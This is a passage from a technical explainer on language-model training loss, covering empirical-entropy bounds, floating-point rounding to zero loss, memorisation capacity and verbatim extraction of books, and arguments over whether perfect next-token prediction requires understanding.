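where the sum runs over distinct documents. If each document in the example corpus occurred exactly twice, the cost would fall by only ln 2, from 23.0 to 22.3 nats per document. If a single page made up half of the corpus and the rest were distinct, the cost would fall to 11.9 nats, or about 0.008 per token at the same length. Only a corpus made entirely of copies of one document has a bound of zero.

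Near-copies don't lower the bound. Two versions of a contract that differ in one name are distinct documents, and the unavoidable loss from distinguishing them occurs at the name instead of in the first few words.

### Short context windows

If a model receives only the last few tokens, contexts that differ only in earlier tokens become identical. Their continuations are then mixed together, which raises the lower bound on the training loss.

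*On the space complexity of one-pass compression* uses the string TORONTO to show how empirical entropy falls as context grows. With no context, the entropy is 1.84 bits per letter. Given one preceding letter, only the letter after O is uncertain, since O is followed once by R and once by N. Each of those two letters takes 1 bit to encode, so the entropy is 2/7, or about 0.29, bits per letter. Given two preceding letters, the next letter is always determined, and the entropy is zero.

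The same is true of longer texts. According to the lecture notes *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), compression based on character frequencies alone typically makes an XML file, which stores structured data, about 35% smaller. Compressing the file to its empirical entropy for five characters of context would make it about 90% smaller.

Developers also often cut long documents into chunks. If the model processes each chunk without seeing the text before it, every chunk counts as a separate document in the formula. Cutting the 15-trillion-token corpus into chunks of 150 tokens would give 100 billion chunks. If they were all distinct, the bound would be 25.3/150, or about 0.17 nats per token, eleven times the bound for whole documents.

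In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) studied how much context makes a passage unique. They built a searchable index of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with their test documents. For each token in the test documents, they looked for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the index. The median run was six tokens long. For more than half of all the tokens, the run was always followed by the same token in the index.

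A passage of ordinary text therefore tends to stop matching anything else in a corpus of this size after a handful of tokens. With a window of thousands of tokens, most of the ambiguous contexts in a training set should be near the openings of documents or in copied passages. A window of five tokens would leave many more ambiguous contexts. Even when the corpus contained only one continuation of a context, the actual next token in the test documents was different about a quarter of the time. A model that gave the recorded continuation a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss on those tokens.

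### What it takes to reach the bound

The empirical entropy depends only on the data, so it doesn't show whether a neural network can reach a loss that low. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives conditions under which a simplified network can. Each context has a fixed list of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. Training changes only a matrix of weights, $W$, which has one row of $d$ weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is calculated by multiplying each number in the embedding by the corresponding weight in the token's row and adding the results.

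One condition concerns the tokens that follow a context in the training data. If "the cat" continues with "sat" three times as often as with "ran", the model has to make "sat" three times as probable, so its logit must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. The data are *compatible* if a single matrix, $W^{\mathrm p}$, produces the correct logit differences between such tokens in every context.

The other condition concerns tokens that never follow a given context. For example, "the" should have zero probability after "the cat", but softmax can only approach zero as the gap between the logits grows. The data are *separable* if a single matrix, $W^{\mathrm d}$, gives equal logits in every context to all the tokens that follow it, and logits at least 1 lower to all the tokens that don't.

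When both conditions hold, the two matrices can be combined:

$$W^{\gamma} = W^{\mathrm p} + \gamma\, W^{\mathrm d}$$

Increasing $\gamma$ leaves the ratio between the probabilities of "sat" and "ran" unchanged, because $W^{\mathrm d}$ gives both tokens the same logit. The probability of every token that never follows "the cat" falls towards zero at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma}$. As $\gamma$ grows, the loss approaches the empirical entropy but stays above it for any finite weights.

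Thrampoulidis proves that both conditions hold if the embeddings have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts and none of the embeddings is a weighted sum of the others. These requirements are sufficient but not always necessary. Meeting them would be infeasible for the 15-trillion-token corpus, because it has trillions of distinct contexts and the embeddings would need trillions of dimensions. Thrampoulidis notes that a nonlinear network can get its extra parameters from more or wider layers instead of from longer embeddings.

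### Which solution gradient descent finds

Under these conditions, the loss can approach the bound along infinitely many directions. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Thrampoulidis proves that under gradient descent, the simplified network's loss approaches the empirical entropy while its weights grow without limit.

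Under gradient descent, the weights also split into two parts. One part settles at finite values that reproduce the counted frequencies. The other keeps growing, and its direction approaches that of the separating matrix with the largest margin among those of the same overall size. The margin is the smallest gap, over all contexts, between the logit of a token that follows the context and the logit of one that doesn't.

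Thrampoulidis tested this on 5,000 artificial sequences with 50 distinct contexts, a vocabulary of 10 and embeddings of 60 numbers. Each context had six possible continuations, and the empirical entropy was about 1.445 nats. Ordinary gradient descent brought the loss close to that value over 10,000 steps, while the weights grew and turned towards the predicted direction. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, produced the same results faster.

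The weights keep growing because widening the gap between token probabilities always lowers cross-entropy, even after the model ranks every token correctly. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) contrasts this with a margin loss, which stops pushing the probabilities apart once the gap reaches a set size.

In the limit, all these solutions give the same probabilities in the training contexts. They can give different probabilities in other contexts, so a training loss at the bound does not by itself determine how the model treats new text.

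### Contexts that recur

Thrampoulidis calls it "essentially improbable" that every context in practical language modelling has only one continuation. This may seem to conflict with a bound of 0.015 nats, which requires the next token to be certain at nearly all positions.

A context that recurs in the training data can have more than one continuation. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". A large corpus could easily contain those eight words many times. But if the model sees the whole document up to that point, the sentence usually comes after paragraphs that occur nowhere else, so the full context occurs only once, with one continuation.

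In the example corpus, the contexts that recur are mostly document openings. If a document typically became unique after ten tokens, fewer than 1% of its positions would be ambiguous, so the bound would be above zero but close to it. Thrampoulidis makes a compatible point in an appendix: as contexts get longer, they generally have fewer possible continuations, and the empirical entropy falls or stays the same.

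### When the network learns its own embeddings

A real network learns its embeddings along with the final matrix. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis by letting the embeddings vary freely, as if the network could produce any embedding for any context.

The logits split into a finite part, which encodes how often each token follows a context, and a growing part, which depends only on which tokens ever follow it. The growing part eventually dominates, so the embeddings of two contexts with the same set of next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies differ. For example, if "the cat" and "the dog" were both followed only by "sat" and "ran", their embeddings would align, and the finite part would still encode any difference in frequencies.

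This was tested on a real transformer, a four-layer model trained on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens. The data had about 3,050 contexts, of which about 400 were distinct, so an average context occurred almost eight times. The loss came within about 0.0001 of the empirical entropy, and the embeddings showed the predicted alignment.

In a corpus where nearly every context has one continuation, all the contexts that precede the token "the" have the same set of next tokens. The theory therefore implies that their embeddings would converge on a single direction. In the limit, the direction of an embedding would indicate only which token comes next.

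It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. The proofs assume that embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but large models usually have far more tokens than embedding dimensions. Zhao and colleagues also derive their results by penalizing large weights and shrinking the penalty to zero. They treat this as a stand-in for gradient descent, but acknowledge that the two may not be equivalent for networks that learn their embeddings.

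### How a computer can report exactly zero

Softmax rules out a loss of exactly zero only in exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision and can report one.

Let $m$ be the correct token's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over all the other tokens, where $u_j$ is token $j$'s logit. The correct token's probability is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so if $e^{-m}$ is much smaller than that, adding it to 1 gives 1. The computed probability is then 1 and the computed loss is $\ln 1 = 0$.

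*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the thresholds for common number formats. The computed loss can round to zero when $m$ exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the threshold is about 5.5, so a true loss of about 0.004 can become zero. With three tokens and logits of 9, −9 and −9, the true loss on the first token is about 0.00000003 nats, and standard 32-bit software returns zero. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, the correct token's logit would need to exceed each of the others by about 28 to reach the 32-bit threshold.

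The same rounding affects the gradient, which the training program uses to update the weights. The gradient for the correct token's logit equals the computed probability minus 1, so it becomes exactly zero when that probability rounds to 1. The gradients for the other tokens' logits stay nonzero until $m$ reaches about 88, because the software calculates them without adding a tiny number to 1.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They studied small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. After a network got every training example right, further updates mostly scaled up its logits. This lowered the loss without changing any answer, until rounding set in. On some training sets, the networks had begun to answer unseen sums correctly, but progress stopped when softmax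 collapse began. The collapse began earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When Prieto and colleagues set the gradients for the correct answers to zero, learning stopped in much the same way.

The rounding can also make training unstable. Adam divides each update by a running average of the size of recent gradients, which shrinks while the gradients are almost zero. If an example then drops back below the threshold, its gradient suddenly returns, and dividing it by the shrunken average produces a step so large that the loss jumps. In one arithmetic task, Barron and colleagues saw accuracy on unseen examples fall from 61% to 23% after such a jump. With a corrected formula that never adds the tiny number to 1, accuracy rose to 85%.

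Rounding can reduce the loss on a token to zero only if the model is nearly certain of that token. After "the cat" in the two-document corpus, a model does best by giving each of the two continuations a probability of 1/2, and the resulting loss is above zero in any number format. So the average training loss can be exactly zero only if every context that counts towards the loss has a single continuation in the training data, just as in exact arithmetic.

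Many training runs would stop short of the rounding threshold or settle just beyond it, because developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Barron and colleagues show that with Adam and weight decay, $m$ stops growing at about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. At the common setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, this limit is 18.4, slightly above the 32-bit threshold. With the corrected formula, the loss on a memorised example would then level off at about $10^{-8}$ nats. In their experiments without weight decay, $m$ kept rising past $\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

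## How much a model would have to store to reproduce its training data

A model whose training loss equaled the empirical entropy could reproduce nearly every training document from its opening words. Its parameters would have to store all the information needed to do this. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is roughly 39 trillion bits, which would fill about 11 trillion parameters at the storage rate measured in small models. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds less than a thousandth of that information.

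### What has to be stored

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from generalisation using the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2 to the power of 100 and the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic predicts the digits without having stored them, and it needs to learn arithmetic only once to answer any number of such questions. Likewise, it needs to learn spelling, grammar and widely repeated facts only once to use them in predicting many texts.

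A model can't predict some details from these regularities, such as which side a coin showed on 3 March or whether a character in a story ordered tea or coffee. These details differ from document to document, so a model that reproduces the documents has to store them for each one.

Let $R$ be the source entropy in bits per token. A corpus of $T$ tokens then contains about $RT$ bits that can't be predicted from patterns in the text. If a model that stored fewer bits could reproduce the corpus, sending the model would transmit the corpus in fewer bits than its entropy, which no code can do on average.

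The model does not need to store the part of $RT$ that identifies each document, which is about 33 bits per document in the example corpus of 10 billion. That is less than 1% of the roughly 3,900 bits of surprise in a 1,500-token document, at 2.6 bits per token.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

To find out how many bits a parameter can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a model can get its loss below 11 bits per token only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the entropy of the whole dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained model.

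They trained each model on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each time. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, and this plateau is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 for those trained in 32-bit. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

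Morris and colleagues then switched to web text, which they cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. A low loss on such text can come from general knowledge of English, so they measured memorisation by how many fewer bits a model needed to encode a training text than a reference model trained on much more data.

The models memorised datasets smaller than their capacity. When the training set was very small, a model given the first 32 tokens of any training sequence completed the sequence exactly. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached capacity. Once the dataset exceeded capacity, that loss fell rapidly and the models stored less about individual texts. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store texts one by one has to lower its loss by storing what they have in common. With enough data, the models completed training sequences exactly about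 as often as unseen ones, so memorisation no longer explained any of the exact completions.

### Other measurements of capacity

Different experiments give different constants. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the narrowest model that ranked the right object first for every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the model's layers stored more facts per parameter as the number of facts increased.

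Every entity in that experiment also had its own row in the embedding table, so the table grew with the dataset and made up 99% of all parameters at the largest size. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, the six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. This is far less capacity than the earlier result seems to suggest, and close to the figure of about 2 that Allen-Zhu and Li had found with invented biographies.

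How much a model stores per parameter also depends on the amount of training. According to Basareh and colleagues, the models in the biography experiments stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. At the low end, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about one trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes over the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that recall in the experiment behind this estimate kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so longer training might reduce the number of parameters needed.

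### Counting contexts instead of bits

A theoretical bound from Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, gives a much smaller capacity. A probability distribution over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V-1$ free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. A model with $k$ parameters has only $k$ numbers to adjust, so it can't match arbitrary distributions in more than

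$$\frac{k}{V-1}$$

contexts. The bound is about twice as high if the distributions come from counting continuations in a finite corpus. Madden and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can reach the same order of magnitude. Its attention layer gives every context a distinct value, a wide hidden layer turns these values into linearly independent vectors, and the output weights then follow from solving a system of linear equations.

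With 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives about 80,000 contexts, roughly the number of tokens in one short novel. A model can memorise far more text than this, because the bound covers the hardest possible case, in which each context has its own arbitrary probabilities for all 100,000 tokens and the model has to match every one. In a real corpus most long contexts have a single continuation, so the model only has to identify that token. This takes at most 16.6 bits per context even if the tokens are random, and about 2.6 for ordinary text once the model has learned the regularities.

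The theory also treats parameters as real numbers, so each one can hold an unlimited number of bits. This matters for another theoretical result that Basareh and colleagues describe, in which about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to memorise $N$ facts. A million yes-or-no facts contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to hold a thousand bits each, which is more than any standard number format can store.

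Madden and colleagues tested their bound on sets of 100 to 1,000 children's stories, each cut to 10 tokens. The largest set had 2,637 distinct contexts. The number of parameters needed to get within 1% of the empirical entropy rose roughly in proportion to the number of contexts, which suggests that ordinary training can find a solution with a model close to the smallest size at which one exists.

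### An estimate for 15 trillion tokens

If a parameter holds $c$ bits, the number of parameters needed to reproduce a corpus is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{T\,(R-\mathcal H)}{c}$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the empirical entropy, now in bits per token. The example corpus has 15 trillion tokens. For $R$, take the constant that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they refitted the Chinchilla formula, 1.82 nats or about 2.6 bits. $\mathcal H$ is only about 0.02 bits, so it makes almost no difference. The model has to store about 39 trillion bits, or 4.9 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that takes about 11 trillion parameters.

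Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the same rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Bits to store | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 39 trillion | 11 trillion |
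| 2.44 bits of surprise per token (original Chinchilla fit) | 37 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 3.69 bits of surprise per token (Llama-3.3-70B on Reddit stories) | 55 trillion | 15 trillion |
| One fifth of the tokens are in exact copies | 31 trillion | 8.7 trillion |
| 2 bits per parameter | 39 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 0.8 bits per parameter | 39 trillion | 49 trillion |
| 16 bits per parameter | 39 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

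The 2.6-bit figure is an extrapolation for a different collection of text with a different tokeniser. It also describes an ideal predictor that has learned every regularity. A real model has learned fewer, so it has more surprise left to store, as in the Reddit row. But if Hilberg was right and uncertainty keeps falling as the context grows, long documents contain less surprise than the estimate assumes.

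If the training data contains exact copies of a text, the model needs to store that text only once. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites duplication rates of 6.7%, 18.6% and 21.7% in three training collections. A model can also save space on near-copies by storing one version and the differences, although near-copies don't lower the empirical entropy.

The capacity figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, more than 500,000 times smaller than the model in the estimate. Those models were also trained on the same strings many times, and a model that sees each document only once or twice would store less. The estimate also omits the parameters needed to store the regularities themselves.

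The last row is the limit for 16-bit parameters, since a 16-bit number can't contain more than 16 bits of information. Even at that limit, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 128 billion bits, a third of 1% of what the corpus requires. The uncertainty in the inputs is far smaller than this roughly 300-fold difference.

Making a model larger doesn't close the gap between what it can store and what it would need to store if the training data grow in proportion. At 2.6 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store its whole training set only if it trains on fewer than about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on almost 1,900.

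### What models reproduce from books

Models store some texts nearly whole. In the standard test, researchers give a model 50 tokens from a training text and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, or a loss of about 0.14 nats per token.

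They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training, and began a new passage every 10 characters. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3, but the share varied enormously between books. The table shows, for two books, how much of the text lay within continuations that had at least the given probability.

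| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only the first few words of the first chapter. The two Llama models are almost the same size, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain how much of a book a model memorises.

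As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training cutoff. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In the rest of one book, every continuation had a probability below $10^{-15}$.

Because unseen prose scores so low, passages far below the 0.1% threshold may still be memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each book, using the highest score in a later book by the same author. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

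Much of this text would never appear in practice. A continuation with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word. For a 50-token continuation, a probability of $10^{-21}$ corresponds to an average loss of about 0.97 nats per token. A model can therefore store a good deal of information about a passage while its loss on that passage remains far above zero.

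### What models reproduce from other text

The 2026 study also measured memorisation of Wikipedia by OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. It compared 5,000 passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the later ones. The 0.04% came from a single match, on text the model had probably seen elsewhere. When the model had to reproduce only 10 tokens, the rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be due to the text being predictable.

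Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found similar results in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, when they searched the full training data of three open models for matches with the models' output. They took 1,000 documents from each corpus and sampled 10 continuations of each document's first 50 tokens. Between 1.0% and 2.2% of the continuations reproduced the document's real next 50 tokens, but 9.0% to 13.6% contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the corpus, usually from another document.

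Such long matches appeared in at most 2.8% of outputs when the prompts were ordinary sentences absent from the training data. With no prompt, the share for OLMo 3 32B was 41.4%, and most of the long matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected for that model were coding exercises and code.

Older estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that such figures are averages for particular models, datasets and extraction procedures.

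At the estimated capacity, a 70-billion-parameter model that stored nothing but training text could hold about 0.65% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and an 8-billion-parameter model about 0.07%. A model might still reproduce 1% of passages sampled at random from the corpus, because some passages are repeated. A passage that occurs a hundred times takes up space in the model once, but is a hundred times as likely to be sampled as one that occurs once.

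### Why repeated text is memorised first

Storing a passage also lowers the training loss more if the passage is repeated. Each bit stored about a passage can lower the loss by up to one bit every time the passage occurs, so a model with limited capacity lowers its training loss most by storing the passages that occur most often.

In experiments, repetition in the training data strongly increases memorisation. *Merlin* cites earlier work in which removing exact duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. In other experiments it cites, memorisation rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, and a near-copy contributed about 0.8 times as much as an exact one. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that larger models also memorise more, and that longer prompts bring out more of the memorised text.

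Barmina and colleagues found that the true continuations the models reproduced came mostly from duplicated documents. But when Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, was given no prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in its training data.

### Whether good prediction requires memorisation

Storing individual examples uses capacity that a model could use for regularities, but Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that it can be necessary for the best accuracy on new data. The argument concerns classification, where a model assigns a label to each input, such as a species name to a photograph. Feldman defines a learning algorithm as memorising an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but a model trained without the example probably would not.

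Datasets often have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of input that may each appear only once in training. As a simplified example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of input, each with an unrelated label, and 10,000 training examples. About 37% of the kinds will appear exactly once, so about 37% of new inputs will belong to one of those kinds. A model that ignored single examples would have to guess the labels of those inputs.

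The model can't memorise only the useful examples, because a one-off oddity looks the same in training as the first example of a rare kind. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes this as a limit of the theory, since models also memorise mislabelled and low-quality examples from the tail, many of which don't help with any new input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof that a learner must memorise examples that are the only ones of their kind, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

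*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle inputs that combine them in ways its training data did not.

For language models, the argument supports storing rare facts more than storing exact wording. If only one training page gives a minor poet's birthplace, a model has to memorise that fact to answer questions about it, which might take about a dozen bits. Reproducing a page of 1,500 tokens would take about 3,900 bits, and most of them would record choices of wording that don't help predict other texts.

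## What perfect prediction of new text would require

Perfect prediction of new text can mean either giving every continuation its true probability or predicting the continuation that someone actually wrote. The first requires a model to infer everything the context reveals about how the text came about, and the second also requires facts that the context doesn't reveal. For some texts, any computer that could be built probably couldn't calculate even the true probabilities.

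### What each ideal demands

What a writer puts next usually depends on things the text hasn't stated, such as what the writer knows, what happened that day or how the story will end. Let $z$ stand for one complete set of such hidden facts, $c$ for the context and $x$ for the next token. The true probability of $x$ is then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\; p(x \mid c, z)$$

A predictor that always matches this number must, in effect, estimate how likely each possibility is given the context and predict what the writer would put next in each case. If a story mentions on page 10 that the heroine can't stand coffee, the model should give "tea" a probability close to 1 when she orders a hot drink on page 200. Where the text leaves several continuations open, the model should spread its probability across them to match how likely each one is. Its average loss then equals the source entropy.

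Predicting the actual continuation would require knowing the real $z$ and the outcome of any later chance events, which can't be inferred from the context. The two ideals coincide only where the context leaves a single possible next token, as in a list of square numbers.

Like the entropy of English, the true probabilities depend on how one defines the source. If the source is a random draw from the web pages that exist today, almost every token would be certain after a page's opening words. Tokens are less certain if the source is the process by which people write, because that process involves choice and accident and could have produced other pages. Arguments about prediction and understanding usually concern this second kind of source.

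### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and longtime chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that good prediction requires understanding. In the podcast interview *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (Greenberg, 2022), he described a mystery novel on whose last page the detective is about to name the criminal. A system that is very good at guessing the next word will have a good guess at that name, and Sutskever argued that it can't have one without going deep into the meaning of the book.

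The argument assumes that the earlier pages favour one suspect, which detective fiction makes partly true by design. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) describes the genre's "fair play" rules as a compromise between giving the story a solution that fits and challenging the reader. Mystery writers therefore plant clues but also try to keep the culprit hard to predict. Sutskever allowed for this by suggesting that a really good system might only narrow the choice to two or three names.

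It also assumes that the model can work out the culprit's name only from the clues. A model could rely on genre conventions, such as the most obvious suspect rarely being guilty, or it could remember the book or a plot summary from its training data. Recall alone could bring the training loss close to its lower bound, so a low training loss is evidence of understanding only if the model is too small to store its training text. Real models are far too small to store all of it, but they can store famous books, so a fair test needs a novel published after the model was trained.

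Another premise is that using the clues amounts to understanding the story. Sutskever was cautious about this and called understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept". He favored prediction because researchers can measure and improve it, which they can't do directly with understanding.

The weakest step is inferring that a model with a low average loss will predict this one word correctly. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects. A model with no idea who did it has a loss of 3 bits on the name, and narrowing the choice to two lowers that by 2 bits. At 2.6 bits per token, the total loss on a novel of 100,000 tokens is 260,000 bits, so narrowing the suspects lowers the loss on the book by less than a thousandth of 1%. Following the plot also helps the model predict many other words, such as what the detective asks next, so the real reduction is probably much larger. Even so, two models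 with almost the same average loss could differ greatly in how well they solve crimes.

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sutskever argued more generally that to compress text very well, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". On this view, the same applies throughout ordinary text, and the detective's announcement is only a vivid example.

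### Experiments with hidden causes

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a mystery novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while a predictor has to work backwards from the clues to the murderer. They built small artificial versions of this situation to test whether next-token training produces this backward reasoning.

One version used Rule 30, a simple procedure for updating a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1, or if its left neighbour is 1 and the other two are both 0. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 32 cells and applied the rule four times. They then hid the first $h$ cells of the starting row, showed a language model the rest and trained it to predict the final row.

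Computing the result was trivial for whoever generated the data, but the model had to account for $2^h$ possible starting rows. Its total loss on the result fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation required for training grew exponentially with $h$. This growth would be expected if the network learned to try every combination of hidden cells and eliminate those that conflicted with the results it had seen so far.

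In an easier version, the data were sequences of 512 symbols drawn from an alphabet of eight. Each sequence was generated from its own random table, which gave the probabilities of what would follow each symbol. The model saw the table with the entries for some symbols missing. The best strategy was to use the visible entries and estimate the others by counting what had followed those symbols earlier in the sequence. The models first learned to use the visible entries and later learned to estimate the missing ones. Their final loss matched the lowest the two methods could achieve together.

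The program that generated the sequences had the whole table and never estimated anything, but training on the next-token loss still produced a method of estimation. This supports Sutskever's general claim in a setting where recall helped little, because every sequence had a new table. But the same inference also improved predictions hundreds of times in every sequence, whereas working out the solution to a mystery novel improves them only occasionally.

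### Text that is harder to predict than to write

People sometimes argue that a model trained to predict human writing can at best match human abilities. Sutskever rejected this argument when Patel raised it in a 2023 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued against it in detail in a short essay about GPTs, OpenAI's series of language models.

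Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that a model with exactly the abilities of the people who wrote its training text could still lower its loss by becoming more capable than they were. His premises are that the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to what a person did write, not on whether it can produce something a person might have written, and that some text is harder to predict than to produce.

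The clearest examples come from cryptography. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Someone can pick the word "swordfish", compute its hash and publish a line with the hash first and the word second. A model predicting that line from left to right has to work out "swordfish" from the hash. A list that gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, poses the same kind of problem, because the primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product.

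Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text:

- The results section of a scientific paper reports what the authors measured. A model has only the preceding sections, so to predict the numbers it would have to foresee how the experiment came out. News reports raise the same difficulty.
- People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.
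- A writer may spend days polishing a page, while a model predicts each token in a single pass through its layers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, puts the number of layers in leading models at about a hundred, though models that write out their reasoning or run code can carry out much longer calculations.
- Someone asked for random words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that knows the speaker well enough to give "mongo" a probability of 20%, which would be a loss of only 2.3 bits on a word that nobody had ever used.

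The context determines the hash and the primes, so even matching the true probabilities requires working them out. For a results section, knowledge of chemistry might be enough to predict that a reaction will work and roughly how well, but the last decimal place of the yield depends on chance events in the laboratory. Predicting "mongo" requires facts about the speaker that the text may not contain.

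A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Fortnow notes that a simple program can generate pairs consisting of $f(x)$ followed by $x$, but that no feasible program can compute the probabilities of those pairs, because such a program could be used to recover $x$ from $f(x)$.

In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a pair is the same whichever half comes first. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order does matter for predictors with limited computing time. They also trained models on pairs of rows, each made up of a starting row and the result of applying Rule 30 to it eight times. The models' loss reached the source entropy when the starting row came first, but stayed above it when the result came first.

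### What training rewards

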